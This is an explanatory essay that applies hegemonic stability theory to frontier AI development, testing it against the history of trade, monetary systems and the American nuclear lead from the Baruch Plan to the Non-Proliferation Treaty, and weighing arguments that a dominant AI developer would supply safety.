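# Hegemonic stability and public goods in frontier AI development

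## What does hegemonic stability theory claim, and why ask it of frontier AI?

Hegemonic stability theory is the claim that an international system is more stable, and better supplied with goods that everyone shares, when one actor dominates it. American scholars developed the theory in the 1970s, mostly with the world economy in mind. Trade and money had run fairly smoothly under British dominance in the late nineteenth century and again under American dominance after 1945, but very badly between the two world wars, when no country led. The dominant actor, called the hegemon (from the Greek for "leader"), is strong enough to set the system's rules and pay for its shared goods alone. In the original literature, the hegemon is a state.

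Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The companies that build them, such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers. These companies compete with one another, and so do their governments. This competition can produce race dynamics, in which developers face pressure to be less cautious because delay may give a rival the lead (the gap between the top developer or country and the next). In *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) compare this with the twentieth-century nuclear competition, where being ahead brought large benefits, and warn that a similar race over AI could cause the competitors to overlook safety. They add that a state with looser rules may gain an edge, which tempts others to loosen theirs.

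Someone who accepts hegemonic stability theory would reply that the race is dangerous because nobody is far enough ahead to stop racing, so the world would be safer if somebody were. That argument could be wrong in several places, and finding them requires a fuller account of the theory.

### Public goods and free riders

The theory is about public goods, which one party can use without leaving less for others and from which nobody can be excluded. A published method for catching an AI model in a lie comes close to being one, because a laboratory in London can use it without leaving less for a laboratory in Beijing, and its inventor can't take it back. A club good can also be shared without being used up, but its members can exclude outsiders, as when a group of companies pools reports of security flaws behind a login.

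A free rider is a party that enjoys a good without helping to provide it. Public goods are prone to free riding because a party that contributes nothing still benefits if someone else provides the good. If every party reasons this way, nobody provides it, even when all of them would have been better off if they had all contributed.

The same problem could arise with safety goods, meaning anything that lowers the risk from frontier AI for more than the party that provides it. Examples include published safety research, incident reports and restraint in development. A company that holds back a dangerous system alone loses the sales and time, while everyone, including its competitors, benefits from the lower risk.

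### Kindleberger and the 1930s

The theory began as an explanation of the Great Depression. In *The World in Depression, 1929–1939*, published in 1973, the economic historian Charles Kindleberger argued that the slump spread so far and lasted so long because no country had taken responsibility for stopping it.

On this account, Britain had stabilized the world economy before 1914. Basis Point Insight's *Prepare For The Global Euro* lists how: British free trade gave other countries a market for goods they could not sell elsewhere, the City of London sent capital abroad when it was most needed, and the Bank of England lent during panics when others would not. The First World War drained the resources that had let Britain do this. The United States now had the resources, but did not yet see the stability of the world economy as its responsibility.

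The consequences became clear in 1931. IR Folks from Times Past's *Kindleberger's History Lesson* (2012) reproduces the economists Brad DeLong and Barry Eichengreen's preface to the book, which describes how a banking crisis began in Vienna, a fairly minor financial centre, and spread to Berlin and then to London and New York because nobody contained it. Governments had meanwhile begun to look after themselves. Kwan's *Watch Out for the Kindleberger Trap* recalls the American Smoot-Hawley tariff of 1930, other countries' retaliation, and the competitive devaluations that followed. In Kindleberger's summary, "the British couldn't and the United States wouldn't."

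(The split is a little neater than the history. Kirkus Reviews (1973), summarising the first edition, described a Britain that by the early 1930s was also choosing to turn away from its world role, because it wanted a free hand with its own currency. "Couldn't" had some "wouldn't" in it.)

What exactly should the stabilising country have done? The answer depends on the edition. The 1973 passage that DeLong and Eichengreen quote has three functions:

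- keeping a market open for distress goods, which producers must unload at almost any price;
- lending abroad for the long term, and lending more when the world economy slows;
- "discounting in crisis", which means supplying cash against sound paper when private lenders have stopped doing so.

A longer version of the list, which Quotewise reproduces without naming an edition, has five items. It keeps the three, with small changes, and adds two: policing a fairly stable system of exchange rates, and getting countries to coordinate their economic policies. Kwan credits all five to the 1973 book, but the passage in that book has only three. Cohen also counts three in *A Really Big Question* (2008), a history of the theory, so the longer list most likely comes from the revised edition of 1986.

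The two additions matter because they give the hegemon jobs that depend on cooperation as well as wealth. A rich country can buy other people's unsold goods, or lend to them, by spending money, but it cannot coordinate economic policies that way because coordination depends on what other governments do. The same difference will matter a good deal for safety goods.

Kindleberger concluded that "there has to be a stabilizer, one stabilizer." Political scientists soon adopted this idea and changed it. In a 1975 book on American power and multinational corporations, Robert Gilpin agreed that an open world economy needs a power to manage it, but he thought that power acts in its own interest, and he used the argument to explain how one dominant economy succeeds another. By 1981 he had added that a rising power will try to change the rules whenever it expects to gain more than it loses by trying.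 Stephen Krasner applied the idea more narrowly in a 1976 article on trade, arguing that trade is most likely to be open while a hegemonic state's power is rising.

In an interview that Cohen quotes, Gilpin later said that Kindleberger saw the United States pursuing "cosmopolitan goals", whereas Gilpin and Krasner made the argument about the national interest. Robert Keohane coined the name "hegemonic stability" after all three had made their arguments, in a 1980 paper, though he did not agree with the theory.

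Kindleberger may not have meant to found a general theory. Eichengreen (1996), in *Hegemonic Stability Theory and Economic Analysis*, calls him the theory's father but says that he meant to interpret one historical episode, and that others then applied his interpretation to "virtually every setting in which nations interact." Applying it to AI extends it further, since many of the actors in AI are companies rather than nations.

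### Why a large actor would pay

The usual explanation for why a country would volunteer to act as hegemon comes from the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), which examines when groups do and don't provide things that benefit all their members.

Suppose a public good costs 10 and is worth 20 in total to a group of five actors. Buying it is clearly worthwhile for the group. If each of the five gains 4, though, an actor that buys the good alone pays 10 to get 4 and loses 6. Nobody buys. Each could chip in 2 and come out 2 ahead, but each would do better still by keeping its 2 and letting the others pay, so the arrangement tends to unravel. (Critics of the theory reply that a small enough group can sometimes hold such an arrangement together.)

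If the cost and the total stay the same, but one actor gains 12 and the other four gain 2 each, the large actor can pay the whole 10 and still come out 2 ahead. It needs no generosity, treaty or promise from anyone. Olson called a group "privileged" when at least one member gains enough from a shared good to pay for it alone.

A large actor has reason to fund a public good alone only if its own share of the benefit exceeds the whole cost, and that depends on the good as much as on the actor. If the large actor gained 9 instead of 12, and the other four shared the remaining 11, it would still be more than three times as large as anyone else, but nobody would buy the good. Eichengreen (1987), in *Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System*, defines a hegemon as a country whose market power significantly exceeds that of all its rivals. An actor can meet that definition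 and have no reason to pay for anything. The same company might fund a modest tool for testing its models but refuse to fund a year's delay.

### Benevolent and coercive hegemons

In Kindleberger's benevolent version of the theory, the hegemon pays for public goods and other countries free-ride. He accepted that the leading country would carry more than its share. In the coercive version, which fits Gilpin and Krasner better, the hegemon makes the others contribute. It may threaten to cut off trade or investment until they do, or force their markets open because that suits its own security.

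This can matter a lot, as an example with the same five actors shows. The hegemon gains 12 from the good, the small actors gain 2 each, and the good costs 10.

| Who pays | Net gain of the hegemon | Net gain of each small actor | Net gain of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no good) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The hegemon pays 10 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| The hegemon pays 6, each small actor 1 | 6 | 1 | 10 |
| Each small actor pays 3; the hegemon keeps the surplus of 2 | 14 | −1 | 10 |

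In every row with the good, the group gains 10. Knowing only that the good exists doesn't tell an observer whether the hegemon pays for it or leaves everyone else worse off than they would be without it. The claim that one dominant actor would supply safety is separate from the claim that one dominant actor would be good for the rest of us, and the table shows a case where only the first is true.

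Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, argued that the two versions should be kept apart because they involve different ideas of what a hegemon is and does. He also pointed out that both assume the goods at stake are public goods. That assumption is doubtful for AI, because a hegemon that can exclude others has a club good to offer and can set the terms of joining.

Eichengreen compares the hegemon to the largest firm in a cartel, which can keep smaller members cooperating by paying them or by threatening to retaliate if they defect. He has doubts about the threat, because in his model of two countries on a common monetary standard, the larger country often prefers to let a small defector go when retaliating would hurt it more than the defection did.

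### The argument as a chain

Put together, the theory is a chain of conditions, and someone could check each of them separately for AI.

1. A dominant actor exists, and its dominance lasts.
2. It can supply the good alone.
3. It wants to.
4. Others accept its leadership.

In Kindleberger's account of the 1930s, Britain was willing to stabilize the world economy but no longer able to, while the United States was able but unwilling. The world went without stability even though one economy was clearly the strongest. For the same reason, knowing who has the most computing power or the best model would not be enough to determine whether anyone will supply public goods in AI.

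A hegemon may lose its dominance by paying for goods that everyone enjoys. Eichengreen reads monetary history as showing that a hegemon's willingness to stabilise the system tends to undermine its capacity to keep doing so. The same could happen to a dominant AI company. If it spends heavily on safety that its rivals enjoy for free, the rivals can put the money they save into catching up.

A single laboratory could plausibly supply some safety goods alone, but it is doubtful that it could supply others. A well-funded laboratory could discover a better way to test models and give it away. But however far ahead it is, it cannot ensure that nobody releases a dangerous system unless it can stop the others from releasing one.

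The hegemon's willingness to provide the public good is the privileged-group condition. Its leadership also needs acceptance, because others may fear the leader. Small countries in a monetary system mostly wanted stable money and had little to fear from whoever provided it. A rival in AI may see the hegemon's dominance as the danger it is racing to avoid. In that case, widening the lead to end the race gives the rival a reason to speed up.

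If one of these conditions fails, the theory gives no reason to expect the good. The good might still arrive by some other route.

### A state, a company or a coalition

Three kinds of actor could act as the hegemon in frontier AI. The theory fits a state most directly, because the United States or China can fund research, regulate the companies on its soil, and pressure other countries. But governments mostly do not build the systems. Tallberg and colleagues described AI development in 2023 as concentrated in a handful of corporations in the United States, China and Europe, so a state would have to lead partly through firms whose interests differ from its own.

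A company has the opposite strengths to a state. It directly decides how its models are trained and when they go on sale, and it can publish what it learns. But it cannot tax anyone or make laws for its competitors, and its government can overrule it. A company could therefore dominate the technology and still be subject to a state's power.

The last candidate is a coalition of states or companies. It counts as a hegemon only if its members can act together, and they must first agree on who pays. In 1973, Kindleberger listed three good possibilities for the future: revived American leadership, European leadership, and international institutions with real authority over their members. He thought the third, which resembles such a coalition, was the most attractive and perhaps the least likely. One of the bad possibilities he listed was the United States and Europe competing for leadership.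 People have roughly the same worry about AI, with China in Europe's place.

In 2017 the political scientist Joseph Nye coined the term "Kindleberger trap" for another bad case, in which an established power stops providing shared goods before a rising one can take over. Kwan argues that the United States and China were falling into it in 2025, but he is writing about trade, alliances and climate rather than AI.

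Few people who write about AI use hegemonic stability theory by name. Tallberg and colleagues judged in 2023 that scholarship on the global governance of AI was mainly descriptive or concerned with policy, and they urged researchers to bring in theories of power and interests from international relations. Applying hegemonic stability theory to AI is therefore largely extrapolation. The AI literature does contain the arguments the theory needs, but in different terms. For example, an author who says that a comfortable lead would let a developer slow down is making a claim about what a dominant actor would want to do.

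## Did dominant states supply public goods in the world economy?

Scholars built hegemonic stability theory on the history of trade and money, so the fairest way to test it is against that history. The hegemon in each case below is a state, either Britain or the United States.

### Trade from 1820 to the 1970s

Krasner (1976), in *State Power and the Structure of International Trade*, assumes that governments want income, growth, social stability and political power over their partners from trade. Open trade raises income almost everywhere, but it also exposes workers to foreign competition and leaves a country vulnerable to partners who might cut it off. A country much larger and more advanced than the rest has the least to fear from either, because foreign trade makes up a smaller share of its economy and its workers move more easily into new industries. It can also threaten to close its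 market, because closure would hurt others more. So it prefers open trade, and it can get other countries to open by offering loans, market access and a trusted currency, or by using force, as Britain did with gunboats.

Krasner's argument works even if free trade isn't a public good, because the hegemon opens trade for its own benefit. He also thought that a world of many small, highly developed states would probably be open without a hegemon.

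To test the argument, he measured openness by tariffs, the ratio of trade to national income, and how much countries traded inside regional blocs. He measured power by comparing the leading states with their nearest rivals on income per head, economic size, and shares of world trade and investment.

| Period | Position of the leading state | What happened to trade | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
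| 1820–1879 | Britain rising | Opened | Yes |
| 1880–1900 | Britain starting to slip | Closed modestly | Yes |
| 1900–1913 | Britain slipping further | Opened | No |
| 1919–1939 | United States now the strongest economy | Closed, sharply after 1930 | No |
| 1945–1960 | United States at its peak | Opened | Yes |
| 1960 to the mid-1970s | United States slipping | Stayed open, and trade grew | No |

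Krasner judged that the evidence confirmed his argument "fairly well, but not perfectly". That seems generous, since only three of his six periods fit, and even those fit less neatly than they appear to. In 1860 Britain had about twice France's share of world trade, but its economy was only 74% the size of the United States', which kept high tariffs throughout. Krasner replied that a hegemon can open trade only where it has influence. That's reasonable, but it means the world's largest economy was outside the hegemon's system.

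After 1945, tariffs came down, but the ratio of trade to national income stalled for much of the 1950s. Trade was also more concentrated in 1954 than in 1938 in all four regional relationships for which Krasner had figures. Both measures improved more clearly after 1960, even though the American lead was shrinking.

Hegemonic stability theory fits the period between the wars worst. By 1928 American income per head was 51% above Britain's, yet Congress raised tariffs in 1922 and again in 1930. Perhaps the United States wasn't dominant enough. Its share of world trade was only 26% larger than that of the next country, and its share of investment 55% larger, whereas Britain's shares in the late nineteenth century had been about double those of any rival. Krasner left open whether the United States was dominant enough, because American policymakers had made so little effort that nobody could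 tell what they would have achieved by trying.

He did notice that policy lagged behind changes in power. Britain's relative position peaked around 1880, but it didn't finally abandon free trade until 1932. The United States became the strongest economy after the First World War but didn't take on a leadership role until after the Second.

Krasner's explanation is domestic politics. Opening Britain's grain market in 1846 strengthened exporters and bankers and eventually ruined many of the farmers who would have lobbied for protection. By the time openness no longer suited Britain, the people who profited from it had more political influence than its opponents. In the United States, a century of tariffs had built up industries that wanted more of them. Congressional committees set the rates and settled disputes between industries by raising protection for everyone. Krasner thought it took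 a catastrophe, such as the potato famine of the 1840s or the Second World War, to change such entrenched policies.

The lag explanation is plausible, but it weakens the theory considerably. The lag was about fifty years for Britain and twenty-five for the United States, and a theory that allows lags of any length can fit almost any record. Such a theory also cannot be used to predict what a dominant state will do in a particular decade, which is what anyone hoping for a public good would want to know.

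### Money, and who helped to manage it

In a 1989 study, Eichengreen asked the same question about three monetary systems. Under the classical gold standard, before 1914, countries fixed the value of their currencies in gold. Under the gold-exchange standard, between the wars, central banks held pounds and dollars as reserves alongside gold. Under the Bretton Woods system, which was designed in 1944 and lasted until 1971, the United States promised foreign governments gold at $35 an ounce, and other countries fixed their currencies to gold or the dollar.

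Britain did less alone to establish the gold standard than hegemonic stability theory suggests. It officially adopted gold in 1821, but almost no other country followed for half a century. Others switched to gold in the 1870s, mainly because new silver discoveries threatened inflation wherever silver backed the currency. The London price of silver fell 15% between 1871 and 1881. Britain didn't dictate the system, but its wealth made gold more attractive, since countries hoping to borrow in London wanted a currency that British lenders trusted.

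The Bank of England did give other central banks a lead to follow. When it raised its interest rate, money flowed to London, and other central banks adjusted their own rates. Eichengreen thinks this worked because central bankers already agreed on the goal of protecting their gold reserves. They all gained by moving together, and the Bank of England was the obvious one to follow. But it was not always the rescuer in a crisis. Kindleberger himself observed that in 1873, 1890 and 1907 it would have been a borrower, and the likely lender in 1873 was Paris.

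Snidal doubted that a hegemon's order necessarily benefits everyone, and the gold standard supports his view. When London raised its interest rate, other European financial centres raised theirs to keep their money from leaving, so the money came from Latin America and other poorer regions, where the convertibility crises happened. The system kept money stable in rich countries partly by destabilizing it in poor ones.

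The theory's best evidence comes from the interwar years, when the world economy had no leader. By the end of 1932, France and the United States had accumulated nearly 63% of the gold held by the world's central banks. Central banks raised interest rates to draw gold from one another, but the increases largely cancelled out and left everyone with more expensive credit and falling prices. Before the First World War, the Bank of England had been strong enough to set its rate with other central banks' reactions in mind, but no central bank did so after the war.

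It's less clear that one rich lender could have stopped the collapse of 1931. Britain borrowed $650 million in New York and Paris with little delay and still had to leave the gold standard that September. Eichengreen argues that much larger loans might have worked if investors had only lost confidence, but would only have delayed the crisis if the British economy had a deeper imbalance.

The early Bretton Woods years, in the late 1940s, are the clearest case of a dominant state successfully supplying public goods. European countries needed American machinery to rebuild but had few dollars to pay for it. Between mid-1948 and mid-1952 the United States gave them $11.6 billion in Marshall Plan grants. It also accepted exports that European and Japanese governments were promoting with special incentives. The United States thus provided finance on a scale no other country could match and kept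 its market open, much as Kindleberger wanted.

But even at its peak, the United States had to bargain over the rules. It first wanted the International Monetary Fund to have a veto over exchange-rate changes. Britain, though exhausted by war and dependent on American money, won the right to devalue when its economy was seriously out of balance and to keep capital controls. The Americans did better on cost. The British plan could have obliged them to finance up to $23 billion of exports, but the final agreement capped their obligation at $2.75 billion.

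By the 1960s the United States could no longer handle emergencies alone, and a group of ten rich countries carried out rescues together. When speculators bet against the dollar's gold price in 1967 and 1968, a pool of governments sold $3 billion in gold to defend it, including $2.2 billion from the United States.

The economist Robert Triffin had identified the underlying problem as early as 1947. As trade grew, countries needed more reserves, and they held many of them in dollars. Each dollar a foreign government held was a claim on American gold, but the gold stock was not growing as fast. From 1965, these claims exceeded the gold available. By supplying the reserves the world needed, the United States had made its promise to exchange dollars for gold less credible.

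Eichengreen concluded that the monetary system "has always been 'after hegemony'", meaning that more than one country was always needed to keep it going. A leader could manage a crisis alone only if it exceeded every rival by a very wide margin. Neither Britain in the 1870s nor the United States in the 1960s had that margin.

### Is free trade a public good at all?

John Conybeare objected in 1984 that free trade is not the public good the theory requires. Trade is excludable, because a country can shut another out of its market by taxing that country's goods. He added that a large country has a selfish reason to do this.

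Suppose a large country imports 100 machines at $10 each and then imposes a tariff of $2 per machine. It buys so much of the world's output that foreign sellers cut their price to $9 to avoid losing too many sales. Buyers at home now pay $11, and imports fall to 90. The treasury collects $180, half from the country's own buyers through the higher price and half from foreign sellers through the lower one. The country also loses about $5 of benefit from the ten machines it no longer buys, so its net gain is about $85, while the foreigners lose about $95. A small country can't gain this way because its purchases don't affect the world price, so its own buyers pay the whole tariff.

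So the country that the theory casts as the champion of free trade is the one with most to gain from a tariff.

Gowa (1989), in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*, thought the critics had overstated their case. She compared the hegemon to a dominant firm, which may hold its price below the most profitable level because a high price would attract competitors. Similarly, a country that squeezes its trading partners encourages them to find other suppliers and markets. Conybeare argued that a country with such worries isn't really a hegemon. Gowa found that unpersuasive, and she seems right, since buyers who have no alternative this year may have several in ten years.

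The sums at stake may also have been small. Gowa cites an estimate by Donald McCloskey that free trade cost Britain at most 4% of its national income compared with the best tariff it could have set. Douglas Irwin later put the loss at about 0.5% in the very short run. When he included the tariff cuts other countries made in response to Britain's example, he found Britain gained overall.

Gowa's answer on excludability is weaker. She argues that treating trade as a public good still captures real obstacles to it, because each country's best policy depends on what the others do, and governments can't easily tell who is cheating. Those obstacles exist, but they don't make trade a public good. A country that can identify a cheat can still shut it out, which makes open trade closer to a club good. The excludability objection weakens Kindleberger's reasoning more than Krasner's, since Krasner's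 hegemon was acting for its own benefit.

### Keeping cooperation going after the leader declines

In *After Hegemony*, Keohane (1984) accepted that American dominance had done a lot to create the postwar economic order, but denied that the order needed that dominance to survive. He argued that the order's sets of shared rules and expectations, which he called "regimes", are easier to maintain than to create.

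His argument builds on a puzzle from the economist Ronald Coase. A factory's soot dirties the washing at a laundry next door. The factory could stop the soot for $10,000, while the laundry would have to spend $20,000 moving its drying indoors. Even if the factory has a legal right to pollute, the laundry can offer it $15,000 to stop, and both gain. On this reasoning, countries should be able to bargain their way to cooperation without anyone in charge.

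Coase's bargain, however, depends on clear legal rights, full information and no bargaining costs, and world politics meets none of these conditions. Keohane therefore argued that if high bargaining costs and poor information prevent cooperation, institutions that lower those costs and improve information should make cooperation easier, even among selfish governments.

For example, the postwar General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) defined what counted as cheating, which made it easier for governments to monitor one another. A country that discriminated against one partner broke a rule that mattered to all of them, and the treaty justified retaliation. Because the same governments kept meeting, one that cheated could expect the others to penalize it in later talks. Governments could also exchange a concession on one product for a concession on another without renegotiating the basic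 rules each time.

This helps explain the 1960s and early 1970s, when trade stayed open while American power slipped. It helps less with 1900–1913, when no body like GATT existed, and Krasner's account of entrenched bankers and exporters fits Britain better. Relying on reputation also poses a problem. Gowa quotes the economist Lester Telser's point that a stock of goodwill tempts its holder to cheat, because cheating can turn it into cash. The prospect of losing future business is what restrains a government, so the arrangement weakens as governments become less sure that dealings will continue.

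A recent formal model supports a position between the two sides. *Equilibrium Trade Regimes* (Carvalho, Monte and Ornelas, 2025) describes a world in which the leading country chooses between trade based on power and trade based on rules, and in which the lead changes hands over time. In the model, moving from power to rules requires a hegemon. Weaker leaders may then keep the rules because they expect to lose the lead themselves one day.

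This works only if countries are patient, setting up the rules is moderately costly, and leadership changes hands often. The last condition is awkward for hegemonic stability theory, because a leader that expects to stay dominant has little need for rules to protect it later. Very secure dominance could therefore make a rules-based order less likely.

### Dominance or rivalry?

Hegemonic stability theory may be wrong about what leads states to build international order. The political scientist Dominic Tierney argues that great powers do so because they face competition, and that a state without serious rivals has little reason to make the effort.

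The American record suggests that an outside threat made the United States more willing to support the world economy. In the 1920s it was rich but did little. It became generous after 1945, when it faced a greater threat from the Soviet Union. Krasner notes that it tolerated Japanese import restrictions and the European Common Market, although both departed from free trade, to keep those countries on its side. American spending on the Korean War also helped relieve Europe's shortage of dollars.

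But Britain began cutting tariffs in the 1820s, soon after defeating its main rival, and governments founded the World Trade Organization in 1995, after the Soviet Union had gone. Rivalry therefore can't be a requirement for supplying public goods. It seems that dominance gives a state the means to supply them, and that rivalry is a motive it sometimes needs.

An international order built to counter a rival tends to exclude that rival. The postwar trading system excluded most of the communist world. This was tolerable because Western countries could still gain by trading among themselves. But excluding a rival would be a serious problem for a public good that both sides have to help provide.

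The strongest defence of dominance since the Cold War concerns peace rather than trade. In *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999), William Wohlforth argued that the United States led in so many kinds of power that no other state could realistically challenge it, which left the great powers with less to fight over. He added that would-be challengers in Europe and Asia would face resistance from their neighbours long before they could match the United States.

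Wohlforth's argument has held up better than many expected. Christopher Layne, who had long predicted that other states would combine against the United States, acknowledged in 2009 that it had so far escaped the fate of earlier hegemons. But nuclear weapons offer another explanation for peace among great powers, so that peace can't be credited to dominance alone. Wohlforth's argument also depends on the lead being too wide to contest, so it offers much less reassurance about a narrow one.

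### The Kindleberger trap

Nye coined the term "Kindleberger trap" for the problem of a state that could lead but won't. He had the 1930s in mind, but he was writing about China. He pointed out that a rising China might do too little, benefiting from an order that others maintained, whereas many people feared that it would be too strong.

The evidence for hegemonic stability theory from the 1930s is mixed. The United States did very little to lead, but it was only modestly ahead of other countries in trade, and loans to Britain in 1931 failed to keep the pound on the gold standard. If the United States had been willing to help, it might have made the Depression less severe without preventing it.

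Kwan's application of the idea to 2025 also changes the roles. Britain was short of money in 1931, but the United States still had the world's largest economy in 2025, so any retreat from its old role was largely a choice. That leaves two countries that could provide public goods but may not want to, and each can hope that the other will.

The model by Carvalho and colleagues makes such a retreat more puzzling. An American government that expected China to overtake the United States would have reason to preserve rules that would later protect the country. If it abandons them, it may not expect to lose the lead, or it may care too little about what happens afterwards. Neither explanation depends much on the country's current power, which is the focus of hegemonic stability theory.

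### Which parts survive?

The political scientist David Lake proposed in 1993 that hegemonic stability theory is two theories, and separating them makes the historical record easier to judge. The first, which he called leadership theory, comes from Kindleberger and concerns the basic infrastructure of a world economy, such as a usable currency and emergency credit. The second, hegemony theory, comes from Gilpin and Krasner and seeks to explain why states choose open or closed trade.

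The evidence supports leadership theory better, within limits. After 1945 the United States supplied Europe with dollars on a scale no other country could have managed, and the scramble for gold between the wars shows the harm done when countries have no leader to coordinate around. But this success came when the United States had an extraordinary lead over other countries and Europe mainly lacked dollars, which the United States could provide. Once that lead had narrowed, even emergency lending required a group of countries.

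Hegemony theory has weaker support. Dominance gave Britain and the United States a reason to want open trade and some power to obtain it, but domestic politics delayed or prolonged their policies by decades. The claim that order collapses when the leader declines has the weakest support, because trade stayed open in two of the periods when, according to the theory, it should have closed.

The historical record gives much more reason to expect a dominant state to supply public goods that it can buy by itself while it is far ahead than goods that depend on how other countries behave. Even in 1944, the United States had to negotiate for the second kind.

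## What did the United States do with its nuclear lead?

People who want the United States to win the race for advanced AI often cite nuclear weapons as a precedent. In his well-known 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the United States must lead in superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and use its lead to "enforce safety norms on the rest of the world." In his account, the United States did this with nuclear weapons by offering help with peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for a nonproliferation regime, with American military power behind the offer. He called this the only path "that's been shown to work."

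Aschenbrenner's plan for AI depends on the order of events. The United States and its democratic allies first build a lead of perhaps two years. Once they are clearly going to win, they offer China and other rivals non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting non-proliferation and safety norms. The rivals accept because they know they have lost. Aschenbrenner doubts that evenly matched rivals could keep a treaty, since either could gain a huge advantage by secretly racing ahead.

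The hegemon in Aschenbrenner's plan is a state that would pay some countries and pressure others to accept its rules. The United States helped build a regime of that kind for nuclear weapons, but not in the order the plan requires.

### The monopoly of 1945 to 1949

Just after the Second World War, the United States produced almost 50 percent of world output, according to Backovsky and Bryson's *Going Nuclear?*, and for four years it was the only country with nuclear weapons.

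The United States kept its nuclear knowledge as a private advantage, even from Britain, which had helped produce it. Zaidi and Dafoe recount in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) that Britain started the first concerted bomb programme, then moved its expertise into the American one as a junior partner. Roosevelt agreed with Churchill in 1944 that the collaboration would continue after the war, but the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 cut off the exchange of weapons information with every foreign country, including Britain.

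Britain restarted its own programme and tested a bomb in 1952. Congress let the exchange of nuclear information resume in 1958, after Britain had also tested a hydrogen bomb. The knowledge then became a club good shared by the two countries. Britain gained access largely because it had shown that it could build these weapons without American help.

The nuclear monopoly didn't give the United States much control over the Soviet Union. It didn't prevent Soviet domination of eastern Europe or the blockade of Berlin in 1948, though nobody can know what Stalin would have attempted without it.

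### The Baruch Plan

The United States offered to give up its nuclear monopoly. In early 1946 a government committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal asked consultants led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer to work out how the world could control atomic energy. According to *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* (2026), their report concluded that ordinary inspection would not be enough. It proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority take over the world's uranium and thorium, from the mine onwards. Once the authority's controls were working, the United States would give up its bombs.

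International ownership would have made cheating easier to recognise. Only the international authority could have run uranium plants, so any national plant would have been a violation. Inspectors would not have had to work out what each plant was for, as they must when countries may run their own.

Bernard Baruch, the financier Truman chose to present the plan, made it stricter. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the original report relied on transparency and cooperation rather than immediate punishment. Baruch wanted guaranteed punishment for violators and wanted to stop permanent members of the UN Security Council from vetoing it. He presented this version to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. The Soviet Union answered within days with the Gromyko Plan, which would have banned atomic weapons and destroyed existing ones before setting up controls.

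Each side wanted the other to go first. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory to inspectors and stop its bomb project while the United States still had bombs, and then to trust the Americans to disarm. Gromyko's plan required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some. American dominance made the disagreement harder to resolve, because nobody could have forced the United States to keep a promise to disarm.

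Zaidi and Dafoe think any one of several causes was enough to make the talks fail. The American and Soviet governments had conflicting interests around the world, and mistrust had been growing since early 1945. By the middle of 1946, the American administration had given up whatever hope it had in international control. Serious negotiation was over by the end of that year, although diplomats continued the talks until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

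If the plan had succeeded, it would have provided a public good, since every country would have been safer without an atomic arms race. But the United States could not provide that good alone, even with a monopoly on the bomb and nearly half the world's output.

Aschenbrenner could reply that the Soviet Union refused because it expected to catch up, and that a country two years behind in superintelligence would have no such hope. He expects a lead like that to overcome even an opponent's nuclear deterrent. Perhaps it would, but then his plan depends on a kind of lead that the United States never had over the Soviet Union, so nuclear history isn't evidence that the plan works.

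### The hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet test, the United States had to decide whether to rush to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times more powerful than an atomic bomb. In October 1949 the government's scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, recommended against it. Two of them, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, suggested inviting other countries to join a pledge not to develop the weapon. In January 1950 Truman asked whether the Russians could build one, heard that they could, and ordered the work to go ahead.

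The United States tested a hydrogen device in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a less advanced thermonuclear weapon nine months later and a fully comparable design in 1955. The American effort gave the United States a private advantage that lasted about three years.

This episode supports Aschenbrenner's worry about close races, because the American government set restraint aside once it had a competitor. But the race wasn't yet close, since the United States had well over a hundred atomic bombs when the Soviet Union tested its first. Fear of losing the lead seems to have been enough to make the government hurry.

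### Atoms for Peace and the non-proliferation bargain

Aschenbrenner's description fits the next stage much better. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace, a programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology through an international agency. That agency, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), opened in 1957. It was far weaker than the authority proposed in the Baruch Plan, because countries kept their own reactors and uranium, and the agency checked that they were not diverting material to weapons.

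Civilian help was a club good, since the United States could refuse to supply a reactor or fuel to any country that rejected its conditions. American nuclear cooperation agreements now impose extensive conditions. New Paradigms Forum's *A New Approach to Civil Nuclear Cooperation Policy* lists peaceful use, IAEA safeguards and physical protection of nuclear material. Partners must also obtain American consent before they enrich, reprocess or transfer what they receive.

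This kind of help also contributed to India's nuclear test in 1974. The plutonium came from a Canadian reactor that used heavy water from the United States. Both suppliers had intended the reactor for peaceful purposes.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty turned this kind of exchange into a general bargain. Backovsky and Bryson trace the push for it to alarm over the spread of nuclear weapons, an alarm that peaked with China's first test in 1964. Countries signed the treaty in 1968, and it took effect in 1970. Members without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept IAEA safeguards, in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. The five members that already had nuclear weapons promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

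The peaceful technology was still a club good, but it helped to provide a public good. When a country decides not to build a bomb, its neighbours are safer whether or not they have signed the treaty.

The United States needed the Soviet Union to make this bargain work. The two superpowers submitted identical draft treaties in 1967, after the United States had dropped plans for a shared NATO nuclear fleet that might have given West Germany a role in using the weapons. Carnegie Endowment (2017) describes Russia as a principal architect of the nuclear order for decades, in partnership with the United States. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe treat the treaty as a case of collusion, in which leading powers coordinated their interests and made it harder for others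 to spoil the arrangement.

The two powers also joined other exporters in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which set common rules for nuclear trade. According to Vaynman and Volpe, the group began partly as a way to keep commercial competition fair. If one supplier insists on safeguards and another doesn't, the careful supplier loses the sale and the buyer gets the reactor anyway. The group could prevent this only if the main suppliers took part.

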